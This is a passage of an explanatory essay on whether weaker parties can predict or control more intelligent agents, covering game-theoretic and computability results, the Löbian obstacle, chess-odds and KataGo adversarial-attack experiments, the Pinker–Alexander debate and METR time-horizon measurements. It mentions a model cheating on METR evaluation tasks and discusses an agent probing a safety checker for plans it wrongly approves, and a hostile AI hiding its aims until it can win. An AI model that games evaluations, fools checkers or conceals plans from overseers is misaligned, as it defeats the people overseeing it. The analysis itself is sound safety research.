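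If the predictor and the chooser each work by simulating the other, each needs to take more steps than the other. That is impossible, so at least one of them will fail to finish. If the chooser doesn't finish, it never learns the prediction, and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, but a predictor with more computing power could have succeeded.

Lewis and Richardson thought the premise was easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. Any given chooser could face a predictor with enough computing power, and any given predictor could face a chooser with enough. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a chooser could both have enough when they face each other.

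Lewis and Richardson also considered an unlimited chooser, who could put off the choice for as long as the calculation took. No limited predictor could succeed against that chooser. But if choosers can be unlimited, so can predictors, and two unlimited opponents might go on calculating about each other forever. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

Their reply is a convincing defence of predictability in principle, but it helps little in predicting an agent smarter than the predictor, because the weaker party will usually run out of time first. An agent with more computing power than its predictor could work out the prediction and defy it, provided it knew what information the predictor was using. The predictor's best protection is to hide that information. Scriven himself observed that a predictor who relies on mysterious data or a mysterious skill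 can succeed only while the data or skill remains mysterious.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Players can also defeat each other's predictions just by trying to win, even if neither cares about surprising the other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves this for a class of repeated games and illustrates it with matching pennies.

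Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, and a dollar is worth the same to both players whether won or lost, each player's best protection is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Neither knows which side the other will choose next, but both know the probability is one half, and in that sense they predict each other perfectly.

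Foster and Young then replace the dollar with different treats. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. When the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat, so neither knows the equilibrium probabilities. They have to learn about each other by playing the game day after day.

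Suppose B has been alternating, and A concludes that B will choose tails next. A wants to match, so A chooses tails for certain. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and chooses heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A rational player chooses at random only if both sides look exactly equally good. Suppose B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will choose heads. B is indifferent only if

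0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(getting chips) = 0.127 × u(getting a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake)

where u is the value B places on each outcome. These values could be any numbers within some range, so an exact match has probability zero. B might hold a different belief after a different history of play, but only a finite number of histories are possible by any given day, which isn't enough to make a match likely.

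That version assumes that the players care only about the current day, but the full theorem covers players who plan ahead, as long as they value later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. The payoffs must differ by small random amounts from those of a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a nonzero probability. The players learn only from each other's past actions. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared gap between the probabilities they forecast and those the opponent actually uses shrinks to zero. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict.

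The proof for patient players starts by supposing that both players predict well. Each can roughly break even by choosing at random, and their gains add up to almost zero, so neither can expect to win much. But if one player strongly favoured one side, the other would predict this and win a lot. Both must therefore keep choosing at random for many rounds, which again requires exact indifference and has probability zero.

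According to the Foster and Young abstract, the failure happens "a positive fraction of the time", so the players may still predict well on some days. The theorem also covers only the players' own predictions. Suppose each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as before, and picks the best reply. In games like this one, the long-run proportion of heads then settles at the equilibrium value. A spectator could learn to predict that proportion even though the players keep getting the next move wrong.

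The assumption about what the players know at the start also matters. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. The economist John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. A player who assumes the opponent chooses heads with some fixed probability is wrong from the start, because a rational opponent will choose heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others.

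Neither player in this theorem is smarter than the other, so the theorem is not about the difficulty of predicting a smarter agent. It also applies poorly to chess. A player in matching pennies loses when the opponent guesses their next move, but a correct guess usually doesn't hurt Stockfish, because a strong move is still strong when the opponent expects it.

### How complex a predictor needs to be

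In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how complex a predictor must be to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s, each produced by some computer program. The complexity of a sequence, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor is also a program, so it has a complexity too. It is given the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol, and it "learns to predict" the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

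No program can learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. For any predictor p, one can write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so p is wrong every time. If p first predicts 0, the sequence begins with 1, and if p then predicts 1, the next symbol is 0. Allowing p to give probabilities doesn't help, because the program can always output whichever symbol p gives the lower probability.

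The program that defies p consists of p and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly any longer than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. If p learns to predict every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less, its own complexity must satisfy

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a fixed number that does not depend on n. Otherwise the sequence that defies p would be among those that p is supposed to predict. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n bits is enough, so the bound is nearly exact.

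This bound applies only to a predictor that has to handle every sequence up to the limit. A very simple predictor can succeed on an extremely complex sequence. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts 0 will be right every time after the first million digits. And any single sequence can be predicted by a program hardly more complex than the sequence, because the predictor can contain the program that generates it.

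Sequences that need a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol appears within 2^n steps for all large enough n. A machine that outputs symbols at any steady rate meets this condition, because 2^n soon exceeds the number of steps the machine has taken. The program will therefore eventually predict such a machine's output perfectly, if the machine works without outside input.

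The program is too slow to be practical. To predict the symbol after the first n, it tries every program up to n bits long and runs each for 2^(n+1) steps, which comes to about 6 × 10^60 steps when n is 100. For real machines, the obstacle is the amount of computation a predictor would need, and the theorem about complexity adds little to that.

Legg's theorem limits symbol-by-symbol prediction of a trajectory but doesn't cover coarse descriptions of where a process ends up. Complexity is also a poor measure of intelligence. A long string of random digits is very complex but shows no intelligence, and a short program can play perfect tic-tac-toe.

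### Whether a program will ever do harm

A result from computer science does restrict predictions of coarse outcomes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D receives its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way.

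*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody could build a general method for preventing a superintelligence from doing harm. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes another program and an input for it. HaltHarm runs that program on the input in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If the program finishes, HaltHarm then harms people, so it does harm exactly when the other program halts. A checker that could tell whether any given program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

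Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The proof is similar, but the behaviour of some program with the property replaces the harmful action. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which are easy to check.

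These results limit prediction of the trajectory, since it is undecidable in general whether a program will ever take a particular action. They also limit prediction of the final state, because "somebody gets hurt" describes an outcome as coarsely as "White has won" does in chess. But they only rule out a checker that is right about every program. It can still be easy to decide whether a particular program will harm anyone, as with one that adds two numbers and stops.

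Alfonseca and colleagues try to extend this to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, and that the world might present it with any input. This strengthens their argument, because the behaviour of one fixed program can be undecidable if it has to run whatever program it receives. But a machine that can run any program need not run every program it is given. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is, if properly disciplined, in effect a universal machine, yet people still make reliable predictions about what their friends will never do.

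The theorem also concerns behaviour with no time limit. One could in principle learn whether a deterministic program will do harm in its next million steps by running an isolated copy for a million steps with the same inputs. Like Yampolskiy's copy, this takes as much computation as the original and requires knowing the inputs, but it is logically possible.

A checker can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't prove harmless. It will block some harmless programs too, so it fails the definition in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which requires a control method to stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. But it would still prevent the harm. Engineers already use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) for jobs such as scheduling trains.

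Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods only work for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence useful for problems like epidemics and poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right about the available methods, but the undecidability theorem doesn't settle the matter, because someone may still be able to prove things about how a particular program behaves even if it is written in an unrestricted language.

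Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general conclusion. Using a different formal account of what it means for a machine to have a trait, Fox finds that Rice's theorem doesn't always settle whether a general method can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral, so such a method may exist for some of these questions. Fox also points out that proving a machine will behave as desired is a very high standard.

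Undecidability doesn't depend on the program being smarter than the checker. Fox argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, and that current physics gives no reason to think that any physical device can compute something a Turing machine cannot. If so, a superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem, and it couldn't predict the behaviour of some simple programs.

### Approving a successor

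Someone who designs an agent has to decide whether to switch it on before knowing what it will do. An AI that builds a better version of itself has the same problem. If the new version is smarter, the AI can't approve each of that version's future choices in advance, so it has to approve the design on more general grounds. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they concluded, from the way it searched through possible moves, that it would try to win. The Alignment Forum calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*.

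The designer reasons about the successor's actions only through logical quantifiers such as "every" and "some". The designer tries to show that every action the successor takes will be safe, without listing the actions. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, discuss how to make this reasoning reliable when the successor is much more intelligent than its designer.

The simplest plan is to build an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some system T of mathematical axioms and rules, that the action is safe. Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can see that the successor will act only if T contains a proof that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also infer from "T proves that this action is safe" that the action is safe.

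The agent can't generally take that step. According to Löb's theorem (1955), if T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. This holds for any consistent T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. So the agent can prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. It would have to check the successor's possible actions individually, which is what it was trying to avoid.

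The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, T also proves that L is provable, and these two results together give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". Combined with the original assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, which makes L provable, and T therefore proves P.

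LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to a chain of agents in which each builds another like itself and the important properties carry over. One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its builder's, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But the proof system then gets weaker with every generation, which makes this a poor approach for agents that are supposed to improve.

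The obstacle applies to one method of predicting a final state, which is to prove within T that everything an agent using T does will be safe. It doesn't make the successor dangerous or rule out other reasons to trust it. Mathematicians, for example, regularly rely on theorems they haven't checked because they think the people who proved them are competent, without first proving that those people's reasoning is sound.

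Later researchers therefore looked at agents that act on probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, though he didn't show that the agents' properties would carry over to their successors. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These results hold only under certain conditions and are far from a method for certifying an actual AI system.

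A different approach, which Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), is to require a proof for each modification a program makes to itself. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system as its code changes, without predicting which modifications it will make, so the approach fits Vinge's principle well. Somebody still has to state the right properties, and for a system acting in the world that may be harder than proving them.

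### Every case and a particular case

In a footnote, Lewis and Richardson distinguished two claims. They accepted that for any predictor, there could be a chooser that it fails to predict. Scriven wanted to show something stronger, that there could be a chooser that every predictor would fail to predict. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because each predictor might fail on a different chooser.

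Legg's theorem has the same form. Every predictor fails on some sequence, but for any given sequence there is a predictor that gets it completely right. In the halting problem, no checker is right about all programs, but each particular program either halts or runs forever, and a one-line checker could print the correct answer. The difficulty is knowing which answer to print. The theorems don't rule out finding this out in a particular case, though it may be hard.

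Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is a simple Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and, among machines of its size that eventually halt, writes the most symbols. Their 2016 paper describes a machine with five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others of that size that nobody had proved would run forever. No general method can determine whether a machine halts for machines of every size. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined whether each of the remaining five-state machines halts and checked the proof by computer. It found methods that worked for different groups of machines and dealt with the rest individually.

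Foster and Young's theorem is a partial exception to this pattern, because it covers almost every combination of payoffs rather than a few specially constructed cases. It is limited to certain kinds of game and to predictions that the players make about each other.

The difference between predicting every case and predicting a particular one matters less if the agent is trying to defeat the predictor. Scriven's chooser and Legg's defiant sequence both work by running the predictor's calculation. An agent with access to a safety checker might be able to do the same, and search for a harmful plan that the checker wrongly approves. A checker that approves only plans it can prove harmless would be much harder to fool, provided its proofs were sound and its description of harm was complete. The agent could still propose a plan that the checker can't assess, but the checker would then reject it.

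## When does the more intelligent side fail to win?

Stockfish's record against amateurs comes from games that begin with equal pieces, so it provides little direct evidence about other kinds of contest. When chess players are badly matched, the stronger one often gives odds, removing some of their own pieces before the first move to make the game worth playing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to find out how large a head start an amateur needs against Stockfish 14.

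### An amateur with an extra queen

In an even game against Stockfish, the amateur titotal had almost no chance of winning. titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, and the Elo formula converts that gap into one win in 1.3 million games. Nobody could play enough games to check this, but titotal suspects the real chance is much lower, close to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

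With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. In these games, titotal tried to avoid gross blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values (queen nine, rook five, bishop or knight three, pawn one), titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If all the bishops and knights are exchanged, the count becomes 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with.

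Smaller handicaps were much harder to win with. When Stockfish was missing both bishops, titotal won two of four games. A missing rook is a handicap only one point smaller, but titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win. A rook sits in the corner until late in the game, so the opening was nearly even, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the material before the extra rook came into play. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every game.

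A material advantage is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has played many games against his students starting without one of his knights. Kaufman estimates that the knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level, 600 when that player is rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who are likely to lose a piece by accident anyway. This is why titotal's father could give up his queen and still beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish could not do the same against titotal as an adult.

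### Engines trained to play with fewer pieces

Stockfish was also a poor choice of opponent for this experiment, as many readers pointed out. It picks moves assuming the other side will find the best replies, which works well in an even game but badly in a lost one. Suppose it is a queen down and must choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 5% chance of beating this amateur. A trap loses at once to one correct reply, but gives it an 80% chance after any other. If the amateur finds the correct reply 60% of the time, the trap wins 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of games, but an engine that expects perfect replies still rejects it. In lost endgames, Stockfish sometimes runs its king far from the action to delay checkmate by a few moves, which makes it easier for the human to win.

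Strong human players set traps. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave up his queen early in every game of one online series and still reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com. He got a pawn for the queen, though, and the games were fast.

Some versions of Leela Chess Zero now do the same. One of them, LeelaQueenOdds, learned to play without a queen against a model of strong human players, so it could learn which positions lead people into mistakes. In March 2025 Kaufman used the odds versions' Lichess results to estimate how strong a human had to be to break even with them in games with five minutes per player and three seconds added per move.

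| Pieces removed | titotal against Stockfish | Lichess blitz rating needed to break even with Leela (Kaufman's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | won about 90% | 2550 |
| Two bishops | won about 50% | no estimate |
| Rook | won about 2% | 3050 |
| Knight | lost every game | 3200 |

titotal's blitz rating on the same site was 1200. At queen odds, the gap of 1,350 points would give titotal an expected score of about one in 2,400 against Leela, though slower games would improve the odds. Kaufman thought that an international master of average strength should come out ahead at queen odds and that a slightly weaker master should come out behind. He expected even Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, to lose a match at knight odds. Yet titotal mentions a grandmaster who won 80% of his games at knight odds against Komodo, a conventional engine.

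It would have been reasonable but wrong to predict from even games that Stockfish would beat titotal without its queen, or from titotal's games that every engine would lose with that handicap. The general point titotal wanted to make still holds, because there is always some handicap that no skill can overcome. An engine left with only its king, for example, cannot checkmate anyone. But the experiment can't show how large a handicap a better player could overcome, and titotal says it reveals very little about what would count as an extra queen outside chess.

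### How a weak Go player beat KataGo

The more capable side can also lose from an even start. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

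"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, which could not learn from the games. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, so it didn't have to be as good as KataGo to predict them. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any professional.

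The adversary won by luring KataGo into one kind of mistake, though it played Go poorly and amateurs could easily beat it. The adversary makes a small, secure group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved, and the capture decides the game. A human player can usually see the danger many moves earlier. More search did not fully fix the problem, as the adversary still won most games when KataGo examined millions of positions before each move.

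People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo program that was far stronger than he was at ordinary Go.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by an overlapping team, tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training a new adversary and then training KataGo to beat it, and replacing KataGo's network with one of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with new variations on the ring.

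These results are a problem for any forecast that treats skill as one number. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. KataGo beats ordinary amateurs practically every time, so it should be at least 600 points above them, which would put the adversary at least 1,200 points above them. But amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, that no set of ratings can represent.

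KataGo's rating comes from games against opponents who were trying to play well. It predicts very well how KataGo will do against similar opponents, but it did not predict how KataGo would do against one that had spent a huge number of games looking for a weakness. A predictor using an agent's record therefore has to ask who the earlier opponents were and how much chance they had to study the agent, as well as how often they lost.

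That is encouraging for a weaker party that can test a stronger one in advance, but less so when the stronger agent keeps learning or nobody has a copy to practise on. Pelrine needed only a few games to use the weakness, but a computer had found it. A capable AI could look for people's weaknesses in the same way.

### Chance, chaos and missing facts

In some contests, even the best possible play can't guarantee a win, so extra skill eventually stops helping. No one has a better than one-in-six chance of predicting the roll of a fair die. A better poker player still loses many single hands, and the advantage shows only over hundreds of them. If a contest happens once and the best available plan has a 60% chance of working, no one should give the stronger side more than a 60% chance of winning, however much stronger it is.

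Chaos can similarly limit prediction even where nothing is random. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting condition grow rapidly. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts calculated that when a ball bounces between round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce.

The growth comes from the curve of the bumper. Take a ball that hits a bumper of radius R almost head-on, and suppose the predictor's estimate of its path is off to one side by a small distance d. The surface at the true point of contact is tilted by an angle of d/R compared with the surface at the estimated point. A bounce doubles the tilt, so the ball leaves at an angle that differs from the forecast by 2d/R. After it has travelled a further distance L, the error is about

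d × (1 + 2L/R)

If the next bumper is two radii away, an initial error of d grows to 5d. The error is about 25 times its original size after two bounces and about 240 million times after twelve. By then, an error that started at the width of an atom has grown to a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper, and the predictor no longer knows which way the ball will go.

More intelligence barely helps in predicting a chaotic series of bounces. Even if the predictor knew the laws of motion perfectly and could calculate instantly, its forecast would fail because of the error in the first measurement. Making that measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about four bounces. The weather is also chaotic, so a mind far more intelligent than any meteorologist would have little advantage in predicting whether it will rain in London on a given day next year.

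Chaos limits forecasts of the path more than forecasts of the outcome. A pinball's bounces are hard to predict, but the ball still ends up in the hole. Chaos makes the outcome hard to predict only when the outcome depends on small details of the path, as it would if there were two holes side by side and we had to predict which one the ball would enter.

The other obstacle is needing a fact that nobody has observed. If a padlock has a random six-digit code, the cleverest person in the world, trying codes one at a time, will need about 500,000 attempts on average, just like everyone else, because nothing they know favours one code over another. Many scientific questions are at least partly like this. If two theories fit every existing measurement equally well and disagree about whether a new drug damages the liver, thinking harder may make one theory look more plausible, but someone eventually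 has to test the drug's effect on a liver.

The need for new experiments slows a more capable mind less when it can learn more from existing data. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can work out in minutes many structures that used to take a laboratory months or years. Its better reasoning reduced the number of new experiments people needed, but only because it could learn from well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had determined by experiment over decades.

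### Pinker and Alexander

In 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quarrelled publicly, partly about the need for experiments. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone. In September he challenged Pinker to a public debate on the danger. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He also repeated his view that most such scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

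In his letter, Pinker argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine.

The first part of that argument is about whether it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another in general. In an open letter, Alexander replied that it obviously does, since GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single general factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a wide range of tests. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper containing a mock proof that no machine can be larger than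 a human. The proof relies on size having several dimensions and some people being tall but thin, which doesn't stop a cruise ship from being bigger than a person.

Alexander has the stronger case here. He cites several occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that language models would improve much, and they then improved a great deal. Pinker conceded in his letter that he had underestimated how capable they would become, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Viewing intelligence as a bundle of separate mechanisms did not help him foresee that one training method would improve so many abilities together.

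But a general factor describes a system's average performance, which can hide a serious weakness. Alexander accepts that AI systems are currently better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest abilities to pass the human level eventually as they continue to improve. KataGo casts some doubt on this. It passed the best human players years ago, and its developers then trained it against its worst known weakness, yet similar new attacks still beat it. Perhaps a much more general system would notice that it was being tricked and change its approach, which KataGo could not do.

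The second part of Pinker's argument doesn't depend on the first. Even if GPT-9 were more intelligent than GPT-6 in every respect, it could still lack a fact that no one has measured. So one can agree with Alexander that minds can be ranked and with Pinker that the highest-ranked mind would have to do experiments. For predicting who would win, it is more useful to ask how many experiments that mind would need and how fast it could do them.

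Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". She also observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

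### Lee's objection

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the limits on intelligence apply to the most important things an AI might try to control. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that superhuman AI is probably coming and that nobody knows how to make it reliably good, but he doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

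Lee finds a tension within the book. Its early chapters argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result. The book compares this to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail, and says of such processes that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". But it also guesses that a superintelligence might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee asks why living things should be too complex for people to understand but simple for an AI. He suspects that organisms, wars and elections are too complex for any mind to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would have to test its ideas in the world, slowly and with many failures.

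The tension is weaker than it looks, because the remark about peacocks concerns the details of what evolution will produce if left to run, whereas someone designing an organism needs only one design that works and can avoid those whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Farmers bred fatter pigs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. An AI might likewise win a war without being able to say in advance how any battle would go.

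Lee's argument about time is stronger. Farmers needed many generations of pigs, and an AI that designs organisms would also have to grow some of them and observe the results. If it needed years of laboratory work instead of a week of thought, other people would have years to notice it, compete with it or shut it down. Neither Lee nor the book gives a measurement of how many experiments would be necessary, so both the week and the years are guesses.

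Lee also thinks chess is a poor model of real conflict. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can be decisive. A rogue AI would begin with far less than governments and large companies already control. Lee points out that Fermi, Szilard and Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but the less brilliant Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge, because building a bomb or breaking a code also took money, factories and thousands of staff. The example shows that clever people do not automatically take power from those who employ them. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the scientists had wanted to take over, since there is no sign that they tried.

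Finally, Lee argues that a person can match a chess engine by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of people and of its rivals, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second best. This could work if the advisers were nearly as capable and did what they were told. But the humans could not check most of the advice, just as an amateur cannot check Stockfish's moves. In chess this doesn't matter, because the second copy is certain to play for the person running it. Outside chess, people would first have to establish that their advisers were working for them. Lee suggests that people could retrain copies to have different goals, but this assumes that the retraining works.

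### Choosing a contest it can win

Someone who expects the more intelligent side to win can accept nearly all of these limits and reply that a capable agent would plan around them. Stockfish had to play titotal with whatever pieces it was given, but a person in its position could have refused the game or waited until they had their queen back. One of titotal's readers argued that a hostile superintelligence would hide the conflict from people until it had made sure of winning.

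titotal's answer depends on the AI being caught early, while it still relies on people for electricity and computers and every army in the world could be turned against it. The reader replied that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. That is true, but it is not a contest between equals in information, since the people running the system can inspect its computers, read its messages and test copies of it. The AI also has to stay hidden from the moment it becomes able to form such a plan, when it may be at its least capable. Whether it gets to choose the contest is therefore uncertain, and it can't be assumed from the fact that choosing would be useful.

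An agent can also deal with chaos by gathering data as it goes instead of relying on a long forecast. A pinball's path is impossible to predict over twelve bounces, but someone who could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce could predict the next one to within about half a millimetre. If they could also nudge the ball each time, they could guide it almost anywhere. Pilots likewise fly through turbulent air by correcting small deviations before they grow. This approach requires frequent measurements and the ability to act on them, and an opponent can interfere with both.

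Finally, an agent can prefer plans that don't depend on any one guess. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. If each step has a backup that is also 90% reliable, each step fails only 1% of the time, and the plan works about 90% of the time. A person who needs to get past the six-digit padlock can bring bolt cutters so that they don't have to guess the code.

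The calculation assumes that the backups fail independently. KataGo's extra search was a kind of backup, but it evaluated positions with the same network, so it often repeated the network's error about the ring. An agent's backup plans can likewise all fail if they rely on the same mistaken belief about the world. Backups also require time and materials, and the weaker side may be able to prevent the agent from getting those even if it can't guess what the agent wants them for.

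## How well can people predict today's AI systems?

Stockfish and KataGo each play only one game, but people use language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, for many kinds of work. Companies increasingly run them as agents, giving a model tools and leaving it to do a long task by itself. People have been best at forecasting how capable the next models will be, worse at forecasting whether an agent will succeed at a particular task, and worst at forecasting how it will behave while working on it.

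### Fitting a trend to capability

Forecasting what AI will be able to do next year means predicting how people will build and improve AI systems. It doesn't require knowing what any one agent will do. The best-known forecasts of this kind use the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than the expert.

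To find a model's horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

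P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a harder task in place of a stronger opponent.

The curve describes an average, and results on individual tasks vary a lot. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

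METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model released m months after one with horizon H₀ should have a horizon of

H₀ × 2^(m/d)

The 2025 paper estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. It put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Ten months later, a seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of about five hours, and a four-month doubling time would give a little over ten. METR estimated the horizon of the leading model in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at twelve hours. The faster trend was therefore fairly close, but a forecast based on the long-run average would have been less than half of METR's estimate.

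That check is imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about thirteen, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that equals about fifteen months of progress, even though METR had already tested the model. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. METR now warns that any measurement above sixteen hours is unreliable with those tasks.

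Cheating can make the range even wider. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

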